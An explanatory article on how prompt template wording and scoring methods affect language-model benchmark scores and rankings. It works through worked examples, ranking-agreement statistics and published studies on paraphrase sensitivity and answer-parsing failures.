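# Randomised prompt wordings in comparisons of language models

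## Why could prompt wording explain a difference between two models?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. To compare two models, companies, researchers and government institutes give both the same test, often hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, and report the share each model gets right. The testers also decide how the prompt, the text given to the model, introduces the question, sets out the possible answers and specifies the form of the reply. These choices can raise or lower the score. If model A gets 80 per cent and model B gets 76, the four-point difference may come from the models or from a prompt that happened to suit A.

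Some evaluators therefore write several versions of the prompt that ask for the same thing, some terse and some wordy, and assign them to the test questions at random. The reason for this is easiest to see in the software that runs the tests.

### From a question to a score

Evaluators call this software an *evaluation harness*. It builds the prompts, sends them to models and scores the answers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, maintains one of the best known. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains another, called Inspect. The stages described in EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* are typical.

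The harness starts from an *item*, which is one question or task in the test, with its scoring rule. On file, an item is basically a row of data with separate fields for the question, the possible answers and the right answer. To make the prompt, the harness inserts the question and options into a *template*, which is the fixed text around an item (instructions, layout, answer format). UK AISI's *Solvers* describes how Inspect does this by replacing a placeholder in curly brackets with the item's text.

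The model returns an answer. The harness extracts the part to be scored, for instance by searching the text for a letter from A to D, and records a 1 if it matches the correct answer or a 0 if it doesn't. In some set-ups the model doesn't write an answer, and the harness instead takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. When answers can't be compared mechanically, as with a question on how to store passwords safely, a second language model can grade the reply, as UK AISI's *Tutorial* demonstrates. The harness then averages the results over all items, so 400 ones on a test of 500 items give a score of 80 per cent.

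In an ordinary run, all 500 items use the same template, so a quirk in the template affects every item. Adding more items does not average out its effect.

Here is an item under a short template:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mars
C. Mercury
D. Earth
Answer:
```

And here is the same item under a long one:

```
Below you will find a question and four possible answers,
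marked A to D. Only one of them is correct. Read all four
and choose the correct one.
```

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mars
C. Mercury
D. Earth

Finish your reply with the words "The best answer is",
followed by the letter you have chosen.
```

Both examples have the same question, options and right answer (C). Everything else belongs to the template. A *template family* is a set of templates like these two, meant to ask for the same thing in different words or at different lengths. Both examples loosely follow layouts in EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats*. In EleutherAI's harness, switching from the short layout to the long one also changes the scoring, from comparing the probabilities of the options to reading a letter out of the text the model writes. To learn about wording alone, an evaluator has to keep the scoring the same for both layouts.

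There is no official template. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares the templates that four software libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 hard science questions. Two of the templates specify the exact form of the reply's last line, but only one of them also includes an instruction to think step by step. OpenAI's library for its gpt-oss models puts the question first and the instruction last. EleutherAI's template ends with an instruction to reason step by step and does not specify the form of the answer. The libraries' default settings also differ, including the setting for how randomly the model chooses words.

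### When each model gets its own template

Suppose that somebody has run two models under two templates, P and Q, and knows all four scores:

| | Template P | Template Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 74 |
| Model B | 76 | 70 |

Call A's average score minus B's, on the same items, the *gap*. It is 4 points under P and 4 points under Q. But few readers of test results have the whole table. More often one laboratory has tested A with P, another has tested B with Q, and a reader sets the two published numbers next to each other: 80 against 70, a lead of 10. The sum behind that 10 is

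(A under P − B under P) + (B under P − B under Q) = 4 + 6.

The difference between the models accounts for 4 points of the 10-point gap, and the difference between the templates accounts for the other 6. If the laboratories had swapped templates, A would have scored 74 and B, the weaker model, would have scored 76. Readers cannot detect this error from the two published scores alone.

When Google presented its Gemini Ultra model, a difference in prompting put it ahead of GPT-4 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Mai and Liang (2024) point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that Google compared Gemini Ultra's score under an elaborate method called "Chain-of-Thought with uncertainty routing" with GPT-4's score under a plain prompt with five worked examples. Gemini Ultra got 90.04 per cent with the elaborate method and 83.7 with the plain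 prompt, while GPT-4's reported score was 86.4. Google's model therefore led by 3.6 points in the published comparison, but would have trailed by 2.7 if both had used the plain prompt. The elaborate method changes more than the wording, but a difference in wording alone could affect a comparison in the same way.

### What a common template repairs

The obvious remedy is to give both models the same template. With P the comparison is 80 against 76, with Q it is 74 against 70, and either way the evaluator reports the correct gap of 4. Moving from P to Q costs each model six points, and the subtraction removes them. This is a *shared wording effect*: a change in score that a template causes equally in every model, so that it leaves the gap unchanged. The evaluator need not know how large the effect is, or which template is the better one. (The scores themselves stay arbitrary. Whether A is "an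 80 per cent model" still depends on the template.)

Large public benchmarks generally test every model with the same prompt. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) observe in *State of What Art?* that collections such as BIG-bench and HELM have a single template for each task. Mai and Liang set out to do the same in their MMLU comparison, which runs on HELM, but using identical text did not make the comparison fair. Claude 3 replied to the standard prompt in whole sentences where the harness expected one letter, so they added a line for that model: "Answer with only a single letter."

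### When the template suits one model better

Now change the numbers:

| | Template P | Template Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 |
| Model B | 74 | 76 |

Model A leads by 6 under template P and model B leads by 6 under template Q, so they tie with an average score of 75. An evaluator who has only template P gives it to both models, as the rule about common templates requires, and reports a clear win for A. A colleague who has only template Q follows the same rule and reports a clear win for B. Running more items wouldn't correct either conclusion, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the gap under one wording.

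Switching from P to Q lowers A's score by 10 points and raises B's by 2. This is a *model-by-wording interaction*, in which a template helps one model more than another and so changes the gap between them. Its size here is the difference between the two gaps, 6 − (−6) = 12 points. In the earlier table, the interaction is 4 − 4 = 0.

Statisticians would split each score into four parts:

score = overall average + model's part + template's part + interaction

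The overall average is 75 in both tables. In the earlier table, model A adds 2 points and B subtracts 2, while template P adds 3 and Q subtracts 3. These effects account for every score exactly. For example, A under P is 75 + 2 + 3 = 80. In the later table, the model effects are 0, P adds 2 and Q subtracts 2. Each score differs from the sum of these effects by 3 points, which is the interaction. It raises the scores for A under P and B under Q and lowers the other two, so A under P is 75 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 80. When the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's under the same template, the template's effect cancels but the interaction remains.

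A shared effect changes both models' scores by the same number of percentage points. A model that already scores 98 per cent cannot gain six points from a better template, so some interaction between model and template is almost unavoidable near the top of the scale, whatever the templates are like.

The same change in wording can raise one model's score and lower another's. When Mizrahi and colleagues changed the single word "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction, the average performance of Flan-T5-large fell by 28 per cent, while that of the larger Flan-T5-XL rose by 46 per cent. Other examples are harder to attribute to wording. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports results from running MMLU through three harnesses in 2023. LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by 63.7 to 57.1 in HELM but lost to it by 48.8 to 52.7 in EleutherAI's harness. The prompts differed in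 small ways, such as whether the word "Choices" appeared above the options, but the harnesses also scored the answers differently, and the scoring may well account for most of the reversal. The same doubt applies to a comparison in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). On a set of science questions, a layout with lettered options raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1 to 72.4 per cent and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2 to 25.9, about the score expected from guessing among four options.

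These models are all old now, and Epoch AI judges that the prompt typically matters little for modern reasoning models on simple tests such as GPQA-Diamond. Prompts still affect some comparisons, though. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that changing the prompting method altered the ranking of six models on five of seven benchmarks, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the best single template was the same across models on only about 30 per cent of datasets.

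### The explanation that a template family tests

One response to these problems is to drop common templates and find the best prompt for each model. Evaluators call this *elicitation*, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows the ability they want to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, makes a good argument for it. According to the guidance, the scoring should always be the same for every model, but a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one. How far to standardise the prompts therefore depends on the purpose of the test.

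Elicitation, however, makes models harder to compare. Each model again has its own template, as in the misleading 80 against 70, and the gap now also depends on how much work went into tuning each prompt. Epoch AI similarly warns that in tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, tailoring the harness to each model makes direct comparison difficult and risks tuning to the test itself. Elicitation is useful for measuring how well each model can do at its best, but a template family is the right tool for checking whether A's lead depends on the phrasing.

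A rival explanation for model A scoring higher than model B is that the prompt template suited A. If so, A's lead would shrink, disappear or reverse under another template that asks for the same thing. To test this, the evaluator writes a family of templates, draws one at random for each item and gives both models the item in that template. The evaluator then measures the gap between their scores across the whole family and under each template separately.

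If P and Q are each used on about half the items, A should be about 4 points ahead overall and under each template with the numbers in the earlier table. With those in the later table, the overall gap should be near zero, with A ahead on the P items and B ahead on the Q items. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses a simple version of the idea in an experiment on five models with tasks that resemble invented languages. Nearly every task had three prompts with the same content but slightly different style, formatting and wording, and the experimenters distributed these at random over 50 runs per model and task.

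Survey researchers have randomised question wordings for generations. In 1941 Donald Rugg published what pollsters call a split-ballot experiment. One random half of a sample was asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. As Frankovic recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75 per cent would not allow such speeches but only 54 per cent would forbid them. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, used national samples to test whether wording also changes how groups compare. Adding a middle option to the answers mainly shifted the overall percentages, much like a shared wording effect. Replacing open questions with closed ones could change the relation between people's answers and their education. This is an interaction, and a researcher who used only one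 form of the question would have missed it.

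## How much do scores and rankings change with the wording?

Rewording a test can change a model's score by a fraction of a point or by more than 70 points. Rewording well-known tests usually lowers scores. Rankings change less. Models that are far apart mostly keep their order, while models within a few points of each other often swap places.

Some experimenters reword the instruction by editing the template and leaving every item unchanged. Others reword the items themselves, so that "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" becomes, say, "Which planet has the smallest orbit?" A template family involves only rewordings of the instruction. Rewording an item can also make it easier or harder, by an amount that differs between items, so the results are more difficult to interpret.

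### Early studies of formatting and instructions

The best-known figure comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023), which changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters and spacing. These changes moved accuracy by up to 76 points. That was the largest difference found, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical change.

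Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks with reworded instructions. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instruction and checked the results by hand. This left about 240 versions per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles, and about 175 for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. For the other 14 tasks, from BIG-bench Lite, they used 7 to 12 instructions per task that other researchers had written. They ran each paraphrase on 100 items and collected about 6.5 million answers from 16 open models. They tested the other four models, all from OpenAI, on a smaller scale because of the cost.

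Small edits sometimes changed scores a great deal. One LMENTRY task asks which of two words rhymes with a third. Changing a comma to a colon in the instruction raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 8 to 85 per cent. Guessing would earn about 50 per cent, so at 8 per cent the model was probably giving answers in a form that the scoring script rejected. Some of the largest changes may therefore have more to do with scoring than with ability.

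In 72.5 per cent of cases, an OpenAI model also scored higher with the benchmark's original instruction than it did on average across the paraphrases. Davinci, the oldest of the four models, scored an average of 21 points higher with the original instructions.

### Measuring whether rankings agree

To find out whether the order of the models changed too, Mizrahi and colleagues used a statistic called *Kendall's W*, which measures how well a whole set of rankings agree. Suppose that m templates each rank n models from 1 to n. Add up each model's ranks, subtract the average total, and square the result. If S is the sum of these squares, then

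W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

If three templates all rank model A first, B second and C third, the rank totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 1. If one template instead ranks B first and A second, the totals become 4, 5 and 9, and W drops to 0.78. If the three orders are ABC, BCA and CAB, every model has a total of 6 and W is 0.

On the LMENTRY tasks, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, which is poor agreement. It was higher on BIG-bench Hard, at 0.63 to 0.87, and varied widely on BIG-bench Lite, from 0.32 to 0.91.

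*Kendall's tau* compares just two rankings. It looks at every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs,

with an adjustment for ties. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. A tau of 0.8 means that 10 per cent of the pairs have swapped.

For 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, Mizrahi and colleagues found two paraphrases with a negative tau, meaning that they ranked more pairs of models in opposite orders than in the same order. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another. However, these are the most extreme pairs of paraphrases, and 175 paraphrases make more than 15,000 possible pairs. W is calculated from all the paraphrases at once, so it better indicates how much a typical rewording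 matters.

Even W probably overstates the effect of the wording. With 100 items, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so models of similar ability will sometimes swap places by chance.

The ranking also depends on how the evaluator combines the results. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place at 74 per cent when each model was scored on its best instruction, but they averaged only 17 and 15 per cent over all the instructions. An evaluator who wants to know the best each model can do would rank them first, but one who wants a model that copes with any reasonable instruction would not.

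### Rewording the questions

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reworded the items but not the instructions. They tested 23 models on MMLU, on 1,000 questions from SQuAD (where the answer is a phrase in a passage) and on AMEGA, a set of 135 open questions about clinical cases. A language model rewrote each item twice, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by changing the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive.

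Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points on average, and changing the syntax lowered them by 1.6. Yet the ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the one with synonyms was 0.98, so only two or three of the 253 pairs of models swapped order. Most of the drop was shared across models. For example, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Large all scored about 80 per cent on the original questions, and they lost 9.3, 9.3 and 9.4 points.

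I don't think the 7.7 points reflect only sensitivity to wording, because some of the rewritten items are harder. One MMLU question asks about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, and the synonym version changes the right answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Much of what the question tests is whether the model recognises the theory's name, which the rewrite removes.

This may also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU, where Kostić and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between a model's size and its drop in score. They conclude that scale can make models more fragile, but the smallest models' scores had little room to fall. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7 per cent on the original questions, about the same as guessing, and lost 0.9 points. On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose less.

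Rankings were less stable on SQuAD and AMEGA, where tau fell as low as 0.87, equivalent to about 16 pairs of models swapping places. On AMEGA, 15 of the 23 models had scored between 34 and 40 out of 50, so a change of a point or two was enough to reorder them.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) similarly report in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* that scores fall while rankings stay fairly stable. One possible reason that scores fall, rather than just vary, is that the models saw the original questions during training, which would give the published wording an advantage over any paraphrase.

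### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

DOVE, released in 2025, is the largest collection of data on prompt variation. It holds 250 million model predictions, but Habba and colleagues, who created it, did not analyse how stable the rankings were. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed ranking stability in *Brittlebench*, applying 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice tests, with two commercial models and six open ones. The changes included typos, missing words, extra spaces, quotation marks around the question, added personas and three kinds of paraphrase.

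Paraphrases mostly had little effect. They changed the average score of Claude Opus 4.5 by less than half a point and those of the three Qwen models by at most 1.2 points. Typos lowered every model's score by between 4 and 9 points. Quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1-8B's score by nearly 22 points, to about the level of guessing.

Some of these changes are harsher than anything in a sensible template family. The typo generator gave each word a 50 per cent chance of an error, and the quotation-mark change added five marks at each end of the text. The results on paraphrases are more relevant to an evaluator who wants to know what happens under a reasonable alternative wording.

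GPT-5 was the exception. It lost about 5 points under each kind of paraphrase, though the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at other settings. Here is how its comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 changes, using averages over the six tests:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.64 | 73.97 | 4.67 |
| Paraphrase with different words | 78.56 | 69.14 | 9.42 |
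| Typos | 74.36 | 64.65 | 9.71 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 72.15 | 69.47 | 2.68 |
| Quotation marks | 76.77 | 73.20 | 3.57 |

Claude leads in every row, so a ranking of these two models would look stable. However, the gap more than doubles under a paraphrase and nearly halves with extra spaces. A reader can therefore be fairly confident about which model is better, but not about how much better it is.

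Some open models changed order when the wording changed. Qwen3-8B normally beats Qwen3-4B by 2.8 points, but loses by 6.5 when the question is in quotation marks. Llama 3.3-70B leads Llama 3.1-70B by 1.7 points on the original questions, but trails it by 1.0 to 1.5 under all three kinds of paraphrase.

Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompt alters the ranking of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases. This figure exaggerates the instability, because one swap between neighbours counts as an altered ranking. They also report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.94. The averages for paraphrases were 0.84 to 0.89, equivalent to about two such swaps. Padding the question with blank lines gave the lowest figure, 0.63. All these results are for prompts without worked examples.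 Rankings were more stable when the prompts included them.

*Brittlebench* also finds that changes to the prompt account for up to half of a model's performance variance. The researchers score each item 1 or 0 under each change, then split the variance of these scores into a part that comes from some items being harder than others and a part that comes from the same item flipping between right and wrong. The figure is the second part's share of the total variance, so it does not mean that half of a model's score depends on the wording.

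Suppose a model always gets 70 of 100 items right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 20 right under half of the changes. Its average score is 0.8, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Each of the 20 unstable items has a variance of 0.25, so together they contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 31 per cent of the total. The model could still score exactly 80 per cent under every change if it always got 10 of the 20 unstable items right.

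A large share of variance is compatible with a stable score and ranking. The share was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is an upper bound, because they ran each prompt only once and some answers would have flipped even if the prompt hadn't changed.

### Seven ways of running the same model

Small differences between competitors are common in research on making models faster. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied one case, diffusion language models, in *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*. Most language models write from left to right, one word or piece of a word at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. Developers have invented several *decoding methods* to speed this up, mostly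 by filling in more than one blank per step, and they often report little or no loss of accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues compared six of these methods with the ordinary slow one, using the same underlying model within each comparison. They had six templates for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and two for a harder maths test. On GSM8K, the average tau between the rankings from two templates was 0.54 for one model and 0.48 for another. This means that switching templates reversed the order of about 5 of the 21 pairs of methods on average.

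The score differences behind these swaps were often tiny. The Elastic-Cache method trailed the slow method by 0.8 points under one template and led it by 0.5 under another. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so a lead of 0.5 points is about six answers. By contrast, the dKV-Cache-Decode method did worse than the slow method under all eight templates, by between 1.0 and 5.8 points.

The templates also differed in more than wording. One GSM8K template contained three worked examples, another contained five, and a third had strict rules for the last line of the answer.

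Zhang and colleagues recommend averaging over several templates. As evidence, they left out each of the eight templates in turn and compared the ranking from the remaining seven with the ranking from all eight. The average tau was 0.94, but the two rankings in each comparison share seven templates, so they could hardly have differed much.

A fairer check compares averages that share no templates. In the published GSM8K scores, the rankings from the first three and last three templates have a tau of 0.62, and those from the odd and even templates have a tau of 0.81. Averaging does help, but the figure of 0.94 overstates how much. In both splits, the same three methods take the top places and the same two come last. The order changes only among the top three and, in the first split, between the fourth and fifth methods.

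### Agents and the newest models

There is less evidence about agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured their robustness to paraphrase. An agent's item is the request it has to carry out, so changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan" rewords the item. Their measure divides accuracy on the paraphrased requests by accuracy on the original ones and caps the result at 1. A model that falls from 80 to 76 per cent gets 0.95, while one that rises from 76 to 80 gets 1. The cap makes sense for someone worried about failures, but it hides gains in accuracy, which could also affect a comparison.

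Overall, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The problems they consider most urgent are inconsistency between runs and the difficulty of predicting when an agent will fail, not sensitivity to paraphrase.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most relevant results for the newest models. Its test consists of 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, many of them about pictures. Eighteen models answered each question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, those five averaged 86 per cent.

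The lower figure counts only groups in which a model gave 16 correct answers in a row, so the 10-point difference does not measure the effect of rewording. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time would do that for only 61 per cent of groups if its errors were spread evenly. The models did better because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

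The variants are also not strictly rewordings, because some change the names, the layout or the picture, and the right answer can change too. Still, two of the findings are relevant to comparisons between models.

When a variant was difficult, it was usually difficult for many models at once. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions together produced 11. This looks like a wording effect shared across models.

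The first question in each group was also about as hard as its variants. For the 12 best models, consistency on the two differed by at most 4.5 points. Kelly and colleagues wrote all the questions from scratch, so no version had the advantage of being familiar from training. The similar difficulty fits the idea that familiarity explains part of the drop on older tests. But it is weak evidence, because they kept only questions and variants that at least one model had got wrong in a trial, which would tend to make the two equally hard.

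The stricter standard also hardly changed the order of the 18 models. Ranking them by complete groups instead of single tries produces only two swaps, both between neighbours. But the gaps between models grew much wider. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on complete groups.

### Why the results disagree

Four of the studies measured how well rankings agree, with quite different results:

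| Study | What it changed | What it ranked | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Instruction | 16 models (LMENTRY) | W from 0.27 to 0.54 |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Instruction | 11 models (BIG-bench Hard) | W from 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Kostić and colleagues | Item | 23 models | Tau from 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Romanou and colleagues | Mostly the item, including typos and padding | 6 models | Spearman from 0.63 to 0.91 without worked examples |
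| Zhang and colleagues | Template, including worked examples | 7 decoding methods | Average tau of 0.54 and 0.48 |

The three statistics are on different scales, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but I think much of the difference between them comes from how widely the competitors' scores were spread. The 23 models that Kostić and colleagues tested ranged from 13 to 86 per cent on MMLU, so a drop of 8 points does little to change their order. The seven decoding methods were within 3 to 8 points of each other under each GSM8K template. A high tau in a study of very unequal models therefore does not guarantee that a 2-point lead will survive a change of wording.

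The type of change matters as well, and testing only near-identical templates can make a result look more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran the slow decoding method under eight templates that differed by only a word or a few characters, and its scores stayed within 1.1 points of each other. Moving to a different type of graphics card changed them by nearly as much. With eight templates that had the same meaning but more varied wording, the scores ranged from 68 to 78 per cent.

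Instructions about the format of the answer may matter more than the rest of the wording. Mizrahi and colleagues added an example of the expected answer format to every BIG-bench Hard template, because the models struggled without one, but they did not add one to the LMENTRY templates. This could be one reason why the BIG-bench Hard rankings agreed better, although those rankings also covered different tasks and left out the five smallest models.

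It is harder to say how much less sensitive to wording newer models have become. The score of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model from 2025, varied by only 0.9 points over the eight near-identical templates, and Claude Opus 4.5 was hardly affected by paraphrases. GPT-5 was affected, at least with minimal reasoning. None of these studies tested old and new models on the same large set of templates, so differences between model generations can't be separated from differences between tests.

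Rankings could still change with the wording even if wording effects were smaller, because the leading models' scores are now often very close. The top four in *Humanity's First Exam* were within 1 point of each other on single tries, so a change in wording could alter their order by shifting one model's score 1 point more than another's.

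## Is the change in the model, in the scoring or in chance?

A model's score can change after a rewording because the substance of its answers changes. It can also change because the scorer fails to recognise answers that are still correct, or by chance, since a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run.

An evaluator who has saved the models' full replies can score them again by another method to see how much of the change comes from the scoring method. Running the same prompt again shows how much comes from chance. If neither explains the change, the wording probably affected the answers.

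### How scorers miss correct answers

In *log-likelihood scoring*, which Biderman and colleagues describe, the harness takes the most probable option as the model's choice and needs no written answer. Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For an option with several tokens, the harness adds up the logarithms of their probabilities:

log P(option) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …

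Each probability also depends on the prompt. Extra tokens can only lower an option's total probability, so long options are at a disadvantage. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) corrects for this by dividing by length, but *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out that the choice of correction is partly arbitrary and affects how models rank.

Scoring by the most probable answer letter suits base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. It can record the wrong answer for a model that tends to answer in a sentence. Suppose that after a short template a model gives the letter C, the right answer, a probability of 60 per cent. After a longer template it gives 97 per cent to "The", because it is about to write "The best answer is C". The letters share the other 3 per cent, and A is slightly ahead of C. The harness then records A, although the model would have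 written C both times.

Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* therefore scored open models by log-likelihood and closed ones by their written answers, so any comparison between the two groups includes a difference in scoring.

*Strict answer matching* compares the model's text with a reference answer. In an example from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". An exact match would score this as 0. Their scorer measures word overlap and gives it 0.5 because one of the two words matches. If one template leads a model to write digits and another leads it to spell numbers out, its score will change even though its answers mean the same thing.

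Scoring rules can often mark correct answers as wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared exact matching with human judgments of 141 answers to factual questions. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which only required the reference answer to appear somewhere in the response, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones.

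An LLM judge can recognise that "Fifty years" and "50 years" mean the same, but its scores still depend on the information it receives. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that were factually correct but did not match the dataset's references. Judges given only the references gave these answers an average of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1. Judges also given facts retrieved from other sources gave them an average of 0.65 to 0.78.

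### Replacing rigid scoring with a judge

Hua and colleagues tested how much apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. The templates varied the instructions, the labels on the options and the requested form of the answer. They scored the results with an LLM judge and, where available, with conventional methods.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of the model Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates under log-likelihood scoring. With the judge, this fell to 0.5 points. Rankings became more consistent too. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two templates, using the same models for both scoring methods:

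| Test | Models | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so 0.50 still means about two swaps. Hua and colleagues report higher correlations for the judge, from 0.90 to 0.95, on the three multiple-choice tests, but those rankings include three commercial models. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models scored well above the four open ones, which makes the overall order easier to reproduce.

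The judge made no difference on MATH because the conventional scorer there already simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. A rigid scorer can therefore be improved without using a judge.

On the three multiple-choice tests, changing the scorer also changed the models' task, because only the judge needed a written answer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the judge's flexibility and how much from letting the models write their answers.

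Hua and colleagues also asked three students to mark answers from one model per benchmark. The answers to 73 per cent of the questions were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, and on GPQA-Diamond this was true of 52 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness, but correctness still changed at least once for about a quarter of the questions. The researchers did not run the same prompt twice, so some of those changes may be due to chance. Others may have cancelled out in the average score.

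### When the answer is in the wrong format

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured accuracy separately from *parseability*, the share of replies from which the scoring script could extract an answer. The study ran four open models on seven tests under five templates, one of which asked for JSON, a data format that other programs can read. With 200 items per test and five runs of each prompt, this produced 140,000 replies. For each model and test, Mehta subtracted the lowest score under any template from the highest. These are the averages over the seven tests, in percentage points:

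| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 got only 0.7 per cent right under the JSON template. It began 85 per cent of its replies with a code fence, a row of backticks marking the start of a code block, although the template forbade such formatting. The script could extract an answer from only 2.8 per cent of its replies.

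Across combinations of model, test and template, accuracy and parseability had a correlation of 0.83. This is partly because the script marks every unreadable reply as wrong, so accuracy can never be higher than parseability. Some of those unreadable replies may have contained the right answer, but the parseability figure can't be used to tell how many. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, so a model that began by reasoning may have reached the limit before it answered.

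Scoring the same replies again is more informative. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) did this in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* after finding a fault in their harness. In one of their templates for ARC-Challenge, they asked the model to think step by step and put the letter of its answer on the last line. The scorer marked a reply correct only if the reply, or its last line, began with the right letter. Models often put the letter mid-sentence, and all five models scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

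The researchers tried two repairs. One searched the replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is". The other added the words "final answer" to the end of each reply and let the model supply one letter. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Average under four other templates | Step by step, original scorer | Step by step, phrase search | Step by step, one letter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
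| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |

On average, the phrase search recovered 94 per cent of the lost accuracy and the added letter recovered all of it. The models' ranking also depended on the scorer. Qwen came first under the other templates. Under the step-by-step template, it came fourth with the original scorer, last with the phrase search and first with the added letter. It sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which caused errors in the phrase search. An evaluator with only the phrase-search results would have concluded that step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen's score by 19 points and lost it first place.

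Another of their results is harder to attribute to the scoring. Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text in two tests where models classify a short passage. Accuracy fell for all five models on both tests, by between 6 and 47 points. On SST-2, where models judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini had both scored about 92 per cent. After the move, Gemma scored 49 per cent and Phi 86 per cent, a gap of 37 points.

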